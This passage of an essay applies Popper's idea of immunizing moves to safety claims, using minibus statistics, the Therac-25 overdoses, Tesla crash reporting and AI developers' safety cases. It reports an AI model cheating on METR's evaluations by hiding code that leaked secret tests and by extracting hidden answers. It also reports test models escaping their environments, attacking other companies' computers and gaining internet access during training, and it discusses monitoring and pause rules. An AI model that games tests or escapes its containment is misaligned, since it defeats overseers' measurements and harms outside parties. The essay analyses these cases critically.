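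An operator can reasonably ask for strong evidence before concluding that the minibus is unsafe, but should need much less before starting an investigation. If a fleet has an excellent record over a long distance, a single report of dangerous behaviour is more likely to be mistaken than the same report about an untested fleet. But checking a false report wastes some of an engineer's time, while ignoring a true one may lead to another injury.

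### Choosing the exclusion rule afterwards

An exclusion rule can look neutral and still be biased if someone chose it after seeing the results. Suppose the engineer has 20 possible rules, such as leaving out journeys soon after a software update or journeys on newly resurfaced roads. Each rule excludes a tenth of all journeys and has nothing to do with collisions. The probability that any particular rule removes three or more of the nine collisions is about 0.053. If the rules are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

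1 − 0.947²⁰ ≈ 0.66

At most six collisions would then remain, one fewer than the seven needed to count against the claim at a 5 per cent cut-off. An engineer who tries all 20 rules therefore has about a two-in-three chance of finding one that rescues the claim, even though every rule is harmless by itself. A reader who sees only the successful rule cannot tell how many others the engineer tried.

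The engineer can prevent this by writing the rule down before the buses start running and applying it to good journeys as well as bad ones. If a problem with the data emerges later, the engineer can report the count with and without the exclusion.

### Observations that nobody can repeat

Popper's concession that scientists may attribute an unrepeatable observation to error is reasonable in physics. In the 1920s, Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment at Mount Wilson and got a positive result that nobody could explain. Later tests were negative, and physicists came to attribute Miller's result to unknown sources of error. This was fairly safe because other physicists could repeat the experiment.

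Safety claims are often about events so rare that, after one occurs, nobody expects another soon. A minibus fleet with three times its permitted rate of injury collisions would still drive about 330,000 kilometres between them. If the operator dismissed each collision because no engineer could reproduce it, the fleet could continue at that rate indefinitely without any collision counting as evidence against the safety claim.

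Popper offers a better standard. When the biologist J. H. Woodger asked him how often an effect must be reproduced, he answered that in some cases it need not be reproduced even once. His example was a report of white ravens in the New York zoo. If the birds died before anyone could check the report, investigators could still question witnesses and examine documents. Accident investigators do the same, because they need a report that others can test, and testing it does not require a second accident.

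### The Therac-25 overdoses

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from complications. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), told several hospitals that the machine could not have caused such injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and government records. Leveson cautions in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about AECL's software development and quality control is incomplete.

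The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays required an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment, because equipment in the beam's path absorbed much of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If it was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a dangerously concentrated beam. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software.

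#### What the probabilities left out

In March 1983 AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The analysts gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (one in 100 billion) that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ (one in 250 million) that it would select the wrong mode, but they justified neither number.

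The analysts also assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining software errors out of the analysis. The tree apparently covered only computer failures from faulty hardware or random disturbances, so an overdose caused by a programming error would contradict neither probability. This immunity was built in, because the analysis excluded software errors two years before the first known overdose. The analysts listed the exclusion among their assumptions, but someone who read only the label "Computer selects wrong energy" and its probability would have thought that the figure covered every cause.

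#### Six patients and AECL's replies

A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, a rad being a unit of absorbed radiation. The doses in the table are later estimates.

| Date and place | What happened to the patient | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Felt intense heat and received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads | Told the hospital's physicist that the suspected fault was impossible |
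| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Received 13,000 to 17,000 rads while the display read "no dose" | Suspected a faulty switch and modified the machines |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Developed a striped burn on her hip | Replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused it |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and died five months later | Called an overdose impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
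| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Received an overdose to the side of his face, and died three weeks later | Reproduced the fault after the hospital's physicist explained how |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died in April | Found a different software error |

When the Marietta patient said the machine had burned her, the technician replied that this was impossible. Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, the company's engineers told him it could not. AECL later said that nobody had reported the incident to it before March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". In *Fatal Dose*, Still recalls AECL also warning him that such talk was libel unless he had proof.

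Operators had learned to discount the machine's warnings. At one clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 malfunctions on some days, which were attributed to doses that were too low. After many errors the operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key, and usually nothing bad happened. One operator testified that her instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. At Hamilton, the operator started the treatment five times because the display showed that the patient had received no dose.

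#### A repair and its five orders of magnitude

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton failure, but it suspected one of the three small switches that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers deliberately created the errors they suspected and found that a single failed connection could make the position ambiguous. They changed the design so that the computer could still identify the position if one switch failed.

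This was a sensible repair, but AECL then told hospitals that it had improved the machine's hazard rate "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet the company wrote in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause of the accident.

In *The Therac-25 Incidents*, Leveson and Turner guess that AECL multiplied the small probability of a switch failure by the probabilities that other protections would fail. They give 10⁻⁵ as a typical switch probability, which would account for five orders of magnitude. They object that such calculations usually assume independent failures and leave out causes that are hard to quantify, in this case software.

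Simple arithmetic shows how much this omission matters. After the repair,

total risk = (old risk from the switch / 100,000) + risk from everything else

If the switch had caused 90 per cent of the overdose risk, repairing it would have cut the total risk only about tenfold, and if it had caused 99.9 per cent, only about a thousandfold. AECL's figure could describe the whole machine only if almost nothing else could cause an overdose, and nobody knew whether that was true.

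The figure then affected how people saw the next injury. Technicians modified Yakima's machine on 5 and 6 September 1985, and a patient there received an overdose in December. The staff investigated seriously, considering chemotherapy as a cause and even X-raying the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes on her skin. But they did not believe that the machine was responsible. The hospital's physicist later explained that this was because of AECL's safety changes and the claimed improvement. The burn was evidence that the changes had not worked, but the staff discounted it because they trusted the changes, and they recorded the cause as unknown.

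#### An empty list of earlier accidents

In February 1986, AECL wrote to Yakima with two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients. By then AECL had known about the injury at Hamilton for seven months, and the Marietta patient had sued it the previous autumn. The physicist at the Tyler hospital says that after the first overdose there, AECL staff also told him they knew of no accidental overexposures.

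Each answer made the next report easier to dismiss. Once the company had attributed one injury to a switch and denied another, it counted no unexplained overdoses, so each new report looked isolated. Considered together, three severe skin injuries from eleven installed machines would have made a common cause much more plausible.

AECL's replies may have been honest. According to Leveson and Turner, comments by FDA investigators suggest that AECL had no procedure for following up suspected accidents, so the people who answered one hospital may not have known what another had reported. The effect on the safety claim was the same either way. Describing the replies as immunizing moves is an interpretation of Leveson and Turner's account, which does not use Popper's or Albert's terms.

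#### The fault that careful testing missed

AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler overdose and could not reproduce its error message, "Malfunction 54". They suggested an electrical problem, which could at least be tested. An independent firm checked for one and found nothing wrong, so the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it injured another patient and displayed the same message.

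The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. On both occasions she had entered "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. Hager found that the speed of this correction mattered. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the software did not detect changes to the prescription. If the operator finished editing within those eight seconds, the screen showed the new treatment, but some of the machine's settings were still those for the old one.

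AECL's engineers tried again the next day but could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them to type faster. Their earlier failure was evidence only that they had not recreated the right conditions. Someone testing a machine slowly and carefully is especially likely to miss a fault that depends on fast, practised typing.

The most misleading instrument readings at Tyler were reassuring ones. During the first overdose, the display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed the machine's detectors. Hager had the same problem when he measured the faulty beam. His first reading was about 804 rads, but he realised that his detector was saturated, extended its range, and found a dose above 4,000 rads. He was right to reject the first reading because he had an independent reason to do so and replaced it with a better measurement.

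There was similar evidence from a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, which sometimes blew fuses three times a week when new students used it and then ran for months without trouble. The physicist Frank Borger eventually traced the blown fuses to the same programming error, which the students triggered by editing in unusual ways. Nobody had taken the blown fuses as evidence about the software, because the Therac-20's protective circuits had turned a potentially lethal fault into a nuisance.

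AECL applied unequal standards of evidence. It accepted a switch failure as the probable cause at Hamilton even though it could not reproduce that failure and its tests were inconclusive. At Tyler, it ruled out an overdose after failing to reproduce the error message. Under the stricter standard, the company should also have treated the Hamilton accident as unexplained and kept looking for the cause.

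#### From one bug to independent protection

In September 1986 AECL told the FDA that its planned corrections improved safety "by many orders of magnitude". The second Yakima overdose, in January 1987, came from a different error. A counter in the software could hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. When the counter was at zero, the software skipped its check of the turntable. If the operator gave a command at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

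An AECL manager said that the planned changes, which technicians had not yet installed, would have prevented this accident too. That may be true, because the changes included an independent circuit to shut off the beam. But an FDA official wrote that, given the machine's history, he was not convinced that the software was free of other dangerous errors. In February the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatment with the machine, and it required a hardware interlock for the turntable.

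This approach dealt with causes that nobody had yet found. The final plan also included a separate device to measure the turntable's position. An independent consultant had recommended one in September 1985, after the Hamilton accident and before four of the six overdoses.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

An evaluator of AI models may have to decide what to do with a test in which the model cheated. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, faced this decision when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Length here means the time a human would need, not the time the model spends working (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according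 to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

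An invented example shows why the scoring rule matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. The three possible rules give these success rates:

- cheating counts as failure: 3 out of 10, or 30 per cent
- METR discards the attempts with cheating: 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent
- cheating counts as success: 7 out of 10, or 70 per cent

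If the model does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones, the same behaviour gives a time horizon below 16 hours under the strictest rule, exactly 16 under the middle one and above 16 under the most generous.

METR's real results differed far more:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
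| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

No rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats is right for every purpose. Counting them as successes probably exaggerates the model's ability, because it has not shown that it can do the task. Counting them as failures may understate its ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Discarding them avoids this choice but left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

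The high values are evidence against a claim that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. METR's standard rule gives the lowest value, so a developer could have published only the 11.3-hour figure and truthfully said it had followed the usual method. Readers would not have known that another rule gave a result more than 20 times as large.

METR did the opposite of an immunizing move by publishing all three values. This kept the awkward observations visible and lets readers who disagree with the standard rule see the result under their own. METR also chose not to claim a precise score under its established rule, which would have been the easiest claim to defend, and said that none of the numbers was a robust measurement.

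METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was not far ahead of other models. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable provisional judgment, but a past trend is weak evidence against a sudden departure from it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

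METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of cheating and concealment by the model, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. An argument that treats misconduct as reassuring deserves suspicion, though METR's version does allow for evidence against it. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour. But detecting clumsy cheating is weak evidence that the same monitoring would catch a more careful model. METR accepts that traditional pre-release testing cannot settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

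The choice of tasks affects time horizons too. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. METR plotted the old and new estimates together, so readers could separate the effect of the new tasks from differences between models.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Longer tasks should help METR measure models whose time horizons exceed the range of the old suite, but METR still has to decide how to score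 cheating. Scoring the open-ended tasks also relies more on human judgment. For instance, METR's staff scored evaluations that AI models had designed and considered none of them useful. For scores like these, evaluators have to set the standard before they see the work and apply it equally to work by people and by models.

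## Narrowing the scope of the claim

The minibuses drove 1 million of their 3 million kilometres in rain, where six of their nine injury collisions happened. The safety claim currently excludes only snow and ice, and an engineer proposes excluding rain too. That would leave three collisions in 2 million kilometres. A fleet exactly at the limit would average two collisions over that distance, and the probability of it having three or more is about 0.32, so the record would no longer count against the claim.

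Lakatos called this kind of narrowing exception-barring, and it may be the right thing to do. If the operator keeps the minibuses in the depot on wet days, passengers avoid the conditions in which most of the collisions happened.

But if the operator edits the safety case and keeps running the buses as before, nobody is any safer. Passengers on the same mix of wet and dry journeys still face three injury collisions per million kilometres, and those who travel only in rain face six. A physicist who restricts a theory only leaves some cases unexplained, whereas an operator who restricts a safety claim but not the service leaves people exposed to a risk that no claim covers. A reviewer of a narrowed claim should therefore ask whether the operator has also restricted the service.

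To suspend the service in rain, the operator has to decide how much rain counts, find a way to detect it, and plan what a minibus does when a shower starts mid-journey. Otherwise the minibuses will regularly end up in weather that the safety case excludes. On wet days without the service, some passengers will drive or walk instead, so the town's roads may not become safer overall.

The engineer should also check whether rain made collisions more likely. If it didn't, each collision would have had a one-in-three chance of happening in rain, and the probability of six or more of the nine happening in rain would be about 0.04. That is fairly good evidence that rain matters, but it is weaker if the engineer also tried darkness, school hours and sharp bends before settling on rain. Testing the brakes and sensors on a wet track would help to settle the question. If the cluster was a coincidence,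 the minibuses are just as dangerous in dry weather, and excluding rain would remove six collisions from the evidence without making the minibuses any safer in the dry.

An operator can also limit the claim to the current version of the software. Suppose the minibuses get an update every 300,000 kilometres, and nine of the first ten versions have had one injury collision each. A fleet at the limit has a probability of about 0.26 of at least one collision over that distance, so no single version's record counts against the claim, but the nine collisions together do. An operator who restarts the count with each update discards most of the evidence. Restarting the count is fair for a fault that the update has fixed, provided engineers have shown that the new version avoids the old collision.

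### Which crashes belong to a driver-assistance system

A driver-assistance system steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible for the car. The driver may take over just before a crash, or the system may switch itself off. If a manufacturer counted only crashes in which the system was on at impact, it would leave out crashes that the system had helped cause.

This can happen in practice. In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. It found that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact.

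Tesla's counting rule covers such cases. InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* quotes the company as counting any crash in which Autopilot was deactivated within five seconds before impact, "to ensure our statistics are conservative". Tesla uses the same window for its more advanced system, FSD (Supervised). The press report *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* quotes Tesla's explanation that the rule also covers crashes where the driver disengages or the system "aborts on its own shortly before impact". If Tesla applies the rule as stated, a crash still counts in the published record when the software switches off at the last moment.

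When NHTSA ordered manufacturers in 2021 to report crashes, it used broader criteria than Tesla's. MalaysiaNow's *Tesla driver-assistance involved in 273 US crashes, says report* gives NHTSA's criteria, and the table compares them with Tesla's.

| | Tesla's "major collisions" | NHTSA's reporting order |
|---|---|---|
| When the system was in use | At any point in the 5 seconds before the crash | Within 30 seconds of the crash |
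| How severe the crash was | An airbag or similar single-use restraint deployed | A death, a towed vehicle, an airbag deployment, or an injury to a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user |

A car at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres in 5 seconds and about 900 metres in 30 seconds. Suppose the system drifts into the wrong lane and the driver takes control ten seconds before a collision. The crash meets NHTSA's time condition but not Tesla's. Now suppose a driver switches the system off at a highway exit, and another car hits them at a junction 20 seconds later. That crash also meets NHTSA's condition, although the system probably had nothing to do with it.

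The regulator can tolerate such false leads because its investigators can discard them. A company estimating a crash rate has more reason to avoid them. Tesla says it uses a five-second window because drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take control. Neither window is obviously right, but Tesla could show how much the choice matters by publishing its crash rate under both.

The difference in severity matters at least as much. If a car kills a pedestrian without deploying its airbags, NHTSA's order covers the crash, but Tesla does not count it as a major collision. Tesla notes that airbags did not deploy in some of the fatal crashes in the federal record. Its main measure therefore detects danger to people inside the car better than danger to people outside it.

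The regulator's count of 273 Tesla crashes also has a weakness, because it leaves out how far the cars drove and so doesn't give a crash rate. According to TechYes, Tesla reported more driver-assistance crashes than any other company, but a company with many driver-assistance cars and automatic crash reporting would probably report the most even if its system were safer than the others.

### Highway miles and the US average

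Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, against a US average of one per 702,000 miles. InsideEVs reported that Tesla told drivers they were about nine times less likely to crash with Autopilot. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*, the Autopilot figure a year earlier was one per 7.08 million miles, so the crash rate had risen by about 11 per cent. Chance might explain that rise, but outsiders cannot calculate how likely that is because Tesla does not publish the number of crashes.

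Electrek (2025) raises that objection and several about scope. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on limited-access highways, which are the safest roads, whereas the US average covers all roads. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and their owners belong to groups that crash less.

An invented example shows how much the roads can matter. Suppose all cars crash once per 2 million miles on highways and once per 500,000 miles elsewhere, whether or not a driver-assistance system is on. If 90 per cent of the system's miles are on highways but only 30 per cent of all traffic is, the crash rates per million miles are

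with the system: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65

all traffic: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.55

The system appears 2.4 times safer even though it has no effect on safety. On these figures, road type alone could produce at most a fourfold gap. Some of Tesla's ninefold gap may come from newer cars, different drivers and a different definition of a crash, and some of it may be a real benefit.

Tesla has a good answer to part of this criticism. For FSD (Supervised), it relies mainly on a comparison with manually driven Teslas, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid comparison. Both groups come from the same fleet and record crashes in the same way. Tesla also gives separate figures for highways and other roads, and it counts crashes regardless of blame, which the safety engineer Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, considers good practice.

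But drivers choose when to use the system. If they switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles and most of the crashes on them go into the manual record. The five-second rule counts against the system only the crashes that happen almost immediately after it is switched off. This makes the system look safer and manual driving look more dangerous, without anyone misreporting a crash.

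The comparison with the US average needs more assumptions. Federal databases do not separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla estimates the split from its own manually driven cars. If those cars crash half as often per mile on highways as they do overall, Tesla assumes the same is true of the average American vehicle.

For the total, Tesla uses federal estimates of vehicles in police-reported collisions in which at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. A car can need towing without its airbags deploying, and a second car can count even if it was barely scratched. Both facts make the US average look worse than it would under Tesla's definition. But many crashes go unreported to the police, which makes the average look better. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could skew the average in either direction. Koopman thinks the comparison overstates Tesla's advantage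 over comparable vehicles and leaves out many significant factors.

In January 2023, Tesla also revised the crash rates in its past reports, explaining that it had found events in which no airbag or other restraint deployed and events it had counted more than once. Removing these was a proper correction because they did not meet its own definition. In the same revision, Tesla merged two categories of driving without Autopilot, one with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking and one without them.

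A merged crash rate must lie between the two rates it replaces, closer to the rate for the category in which cars drove further. According to a study described in The Autopian, the revised rates can be right only if cars drove at least 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them. That is unlikely, since drivers rarely turn these features off. There may be an innocent explanation, but outsiders would need the crash counts and distances to find it.

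### Defending a narrow claim and advertising a broad one

People can also narrow a claim to defend it and then widen it again. Suppose the minibus operator's leaflet promises safe travel in all seasons. After a collision in the rain, the operator replies that its safety case covers only dry weather, and then keeps handing out the same leaflet. This is the motte and bailey pattern from Boudry's study of pseudoscience.

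Tesla's ninefold comparison can be misread in a similar way. Its figures support the narrow claim that cars using Autopilot, mostly on highways, have fewer serious crashes per mile than American vehicles have on all roads. A driver may take this to mean that turning on Autopilot makes any journey nine times safer, which the figures do not show. Tesla writes that the improvement in safety with FSD (Supervised) is "clear and undeniable" despite the limitations it has just listed.

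Calling this a motte and bailey is an interpretation that fits only partly. Tesla bases its conclusion about FSD (Supervised) on the comparison within its own fleet and uses the US average only to reinforce it. The fleet comparison is a real argument, but it is weaker because drivers choose when to use the system. A company can make misreading less likely by stating the roads covered, the comparison group and the definition of a crash next to the headline number.

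### When drivers can leave the intended conditions

Safety engineers normally assess an automated vehicle only within its operational design domain. They also draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) warns that a boundary drawn too small leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, and one drawn too large holds the designer responsible for risks that nobody on the project can control.

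Drivers can easily use a driver-assistance system outside its intended domain because they decide where to switch it on. The NTSB investigated a crash in which a Tesla with its Autosteer lane-keeping system in use ran under a semitrailer at an intersection, killing the driver. If designers intend a system only for roads without crossing traffic, but drivers can switch it on anywhere, we can learn little from the domain in the safety case about where people are at risk. Software can enforce the restriction by checking a map and preventing the system from starting on unsuitable roads, whereas a warning in the manual relies on each driver to follow it.

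An operator of driverless vehicles has more control, since it can keep them in the depot, but it still needs a plan for surprises. According to the *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023), behaviour specified as safe under normal conditions may become unsafe in situations nobody foresaw.

### Safety arguments that begin at release

Early safety arguments for AI models mostly concerned the period after release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an argument that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. Feakins and colleagues find that much of the later literature either covers only deployment or treats development briefly. One influential framework applies the safety case to a "deployment window", though its creators say developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Feakins and colleagues want the safety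 case to cover a model's whole life, from decisions about how to train it to its retirement.

Developers now let models run code and use tools during training and testing, so a model can harm outsiders before its release. This weakens the case for focusing on release, which assumes that a model can do little harm before then because few people use it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that models had escaped from tests and attacked other computers, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. Anthropic and Meta attributed their own incidents to misconfigured tests.

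None of these incidents can refute a claim limited to the use of released models, just as collisions in rain cannot refute a claim limited to dry weather. Hugging Face still bore the risk, although it had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the tests. Researchers had already limited the claim to deployment when the incidents occurred, so it had this protection from the start. None of the companies is known to have used the limit to dismiss an incident.

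METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the companies' own policies went beyond deployment and included plans for evaluations during training. But their strictest duties could still begin late. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and required them during development as well only for a model at the higher "Critical" level. On 7 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.

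OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

The July incident led OpenAI to restrict its operations as well as revise its documents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that more capable models are riskier to develop and test. The company had been monitoring internal deployments and frontier training runs, but not every run in which a model could use tools. It extended this monitoring to every run involving tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the run was an evaluation or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing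 cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI also paused runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new security requirements. Similarly, a bus operator might find that its safety case does not cover rain and keep its buses in the depot until the case covers it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause, after a model in limited internal use failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI built new evaluations and added monitoring before it restored limited access.

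### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends safety cases to training itself. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An escape during training would then count against the safety argument for that run. Eight days before it was published, a model in training had used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited internet access. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

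The guidelines describe the safeguards that a safety case should cover and how the company should review it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives these details:

- Someone outside the training team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond.
- The senior leaders who review the safety case include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
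- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company starts its plan for pausing every affected run.
- After investigating a serious incident, the company publishes its findings.

The provision on new problems is the most relevant to changes of scope, because it connects the safety case to the operation it covers. If people discover an assumption was wrong, they cannot exclude the affected runs from the safety case and let those runs continue.

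It is less clear how firmly OpenAI has committed itself. It says such documentation "should be required" and treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" it is building towards. It calls its recommendations initial guidelines and says it is still working on a framework to codify them. According to 卜, OpenAI was already applying them internally. The recommendations are therefore more than a statement of principle, but they are not yet a finished rule to which a reader could hold the company.

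The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI had other rules for deployment, but a model that was safe enough to train could still become dangerous when employees gave it access to more systems, and a training safety case does not cover that change.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi calls the full guidelines a good aspirational list but does not think that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would make the claim rule out more, because a failed escape would contradict the claim that no model tried to reach the internet, but not the claim that no model reached it.

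In November, OpenAI described its approach to all the stages together in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Models train without live internet access, and the company relies more on their alignment once they have wider access. This fills much of the gap between the earlier documents, but OpenAI monitors frontier models only in "most" deployment settings, including all internal ones that involve tools, so the remaining settings need some other protection.

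Four outside organisations have also agreed to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards, starting with training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single confirmed attempt would contradict that claim, even if the model was never released. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

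## Discrediting critics and promising later answers

The minibus company can also try to discredit its critic without changing its safety claim or its accident record. Suppose the town hires a statistician, who points out that a fleet at the claimed limit would have had only about a 0.004 probability of so many collisions. The company replies that she has never worked on automated vehicles and does not understand the system. That may be true, but anyone who repeats her calculation will get the same result.

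The company might have a better reply, which is that her calculation treats the collisions as independent although three of them happened at the same bus stop. The town can check the locations on a map. The company may have this objection in mind when it says "She does not understand the system", in which case the town should ask it to state the objection in full.

The company can also promise that its engineers will explain the collisions in the next phase of the project, and meanwhile keep reporting the safety claim as met. Both replies fall under Popper's fourth stratagem, which includes doubting a critic's acumen and promising a derivation that nobody has yet found.

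### When a critic's competence matters

A critic's competence matters when other people have to take the critic's word. If the statistician says the brakes felt weak, the company can fairly answer that a test driver's impression would be worth more than hers.

A poor track record is also relevant, but it justifies less than people think. Suppose eight of her last ten objections were mistaken. If her next objection is only as reliable as those ten, it still has about a one-in-five chance of being right. That easily justifies a day of an engineer's time when people could get hurt. The town should also ask who decided that the eight were mistaken, because it may have been the company.

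Assessors do sometimes understand less than the developers whose work they assess. In *Safety Cases*, a review of research on whether safety cases work, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins list an imbalance in skills between developers and assessors among the weaknesses that researchers have reported. But when a company dismisses an objection by calling its assessor incompetent, it also undermines the assessor's approval of the rest of the safety argument.

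The same review has a good example of how to answer critics without discussing their competence as engineers. Some critics, including Leveson, have suggested that safety cases may do harm even if one ignores their cost. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the criticism because it rests on a false premise, such as the belief that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, which one can test by looking at when engineers write them. Habli and colleagues accept other criticisms as credible, such as the risk that people building a case will notice mainly the evidence that supports it. They also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor.

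### Open hazards under a finished claim

Engineers call a hazard open while they still have work to do on it. Every unfinished safety case has open hazards, and they are not adverse evidence in themselves. They become a problem when people report the top-level claim as met before closing them.

Suppose the minibus company lists ten hazards. It has analysed six of them and estimates that together they cause 0.7 injury collisions per million kilometres. The claim allows 1 per million, so it holds only if the four open hazards together cause no more than 0.3. Nobody has estimated them, so nobody knows whether the claim holds. Calling the analysis "60 per cent complete" could also mislead readers into assuming that the four open hazards account for 40 per cent of the risk. They could account for most of it, because people often leave the hardest problems until last.

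A promise to finish the work does not fill the gap in a safety case. Without a deadline, the promise "Our engineers will resolve the remaining hazards" also has no potential falsifiers, because however long the hazards stay open, the engineers may still resolve them later. If the company uses this promise to answer an objection while reporting the claim as met, it makes an immunizing move, because it never considers the objection.

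### The Nimrod safety case

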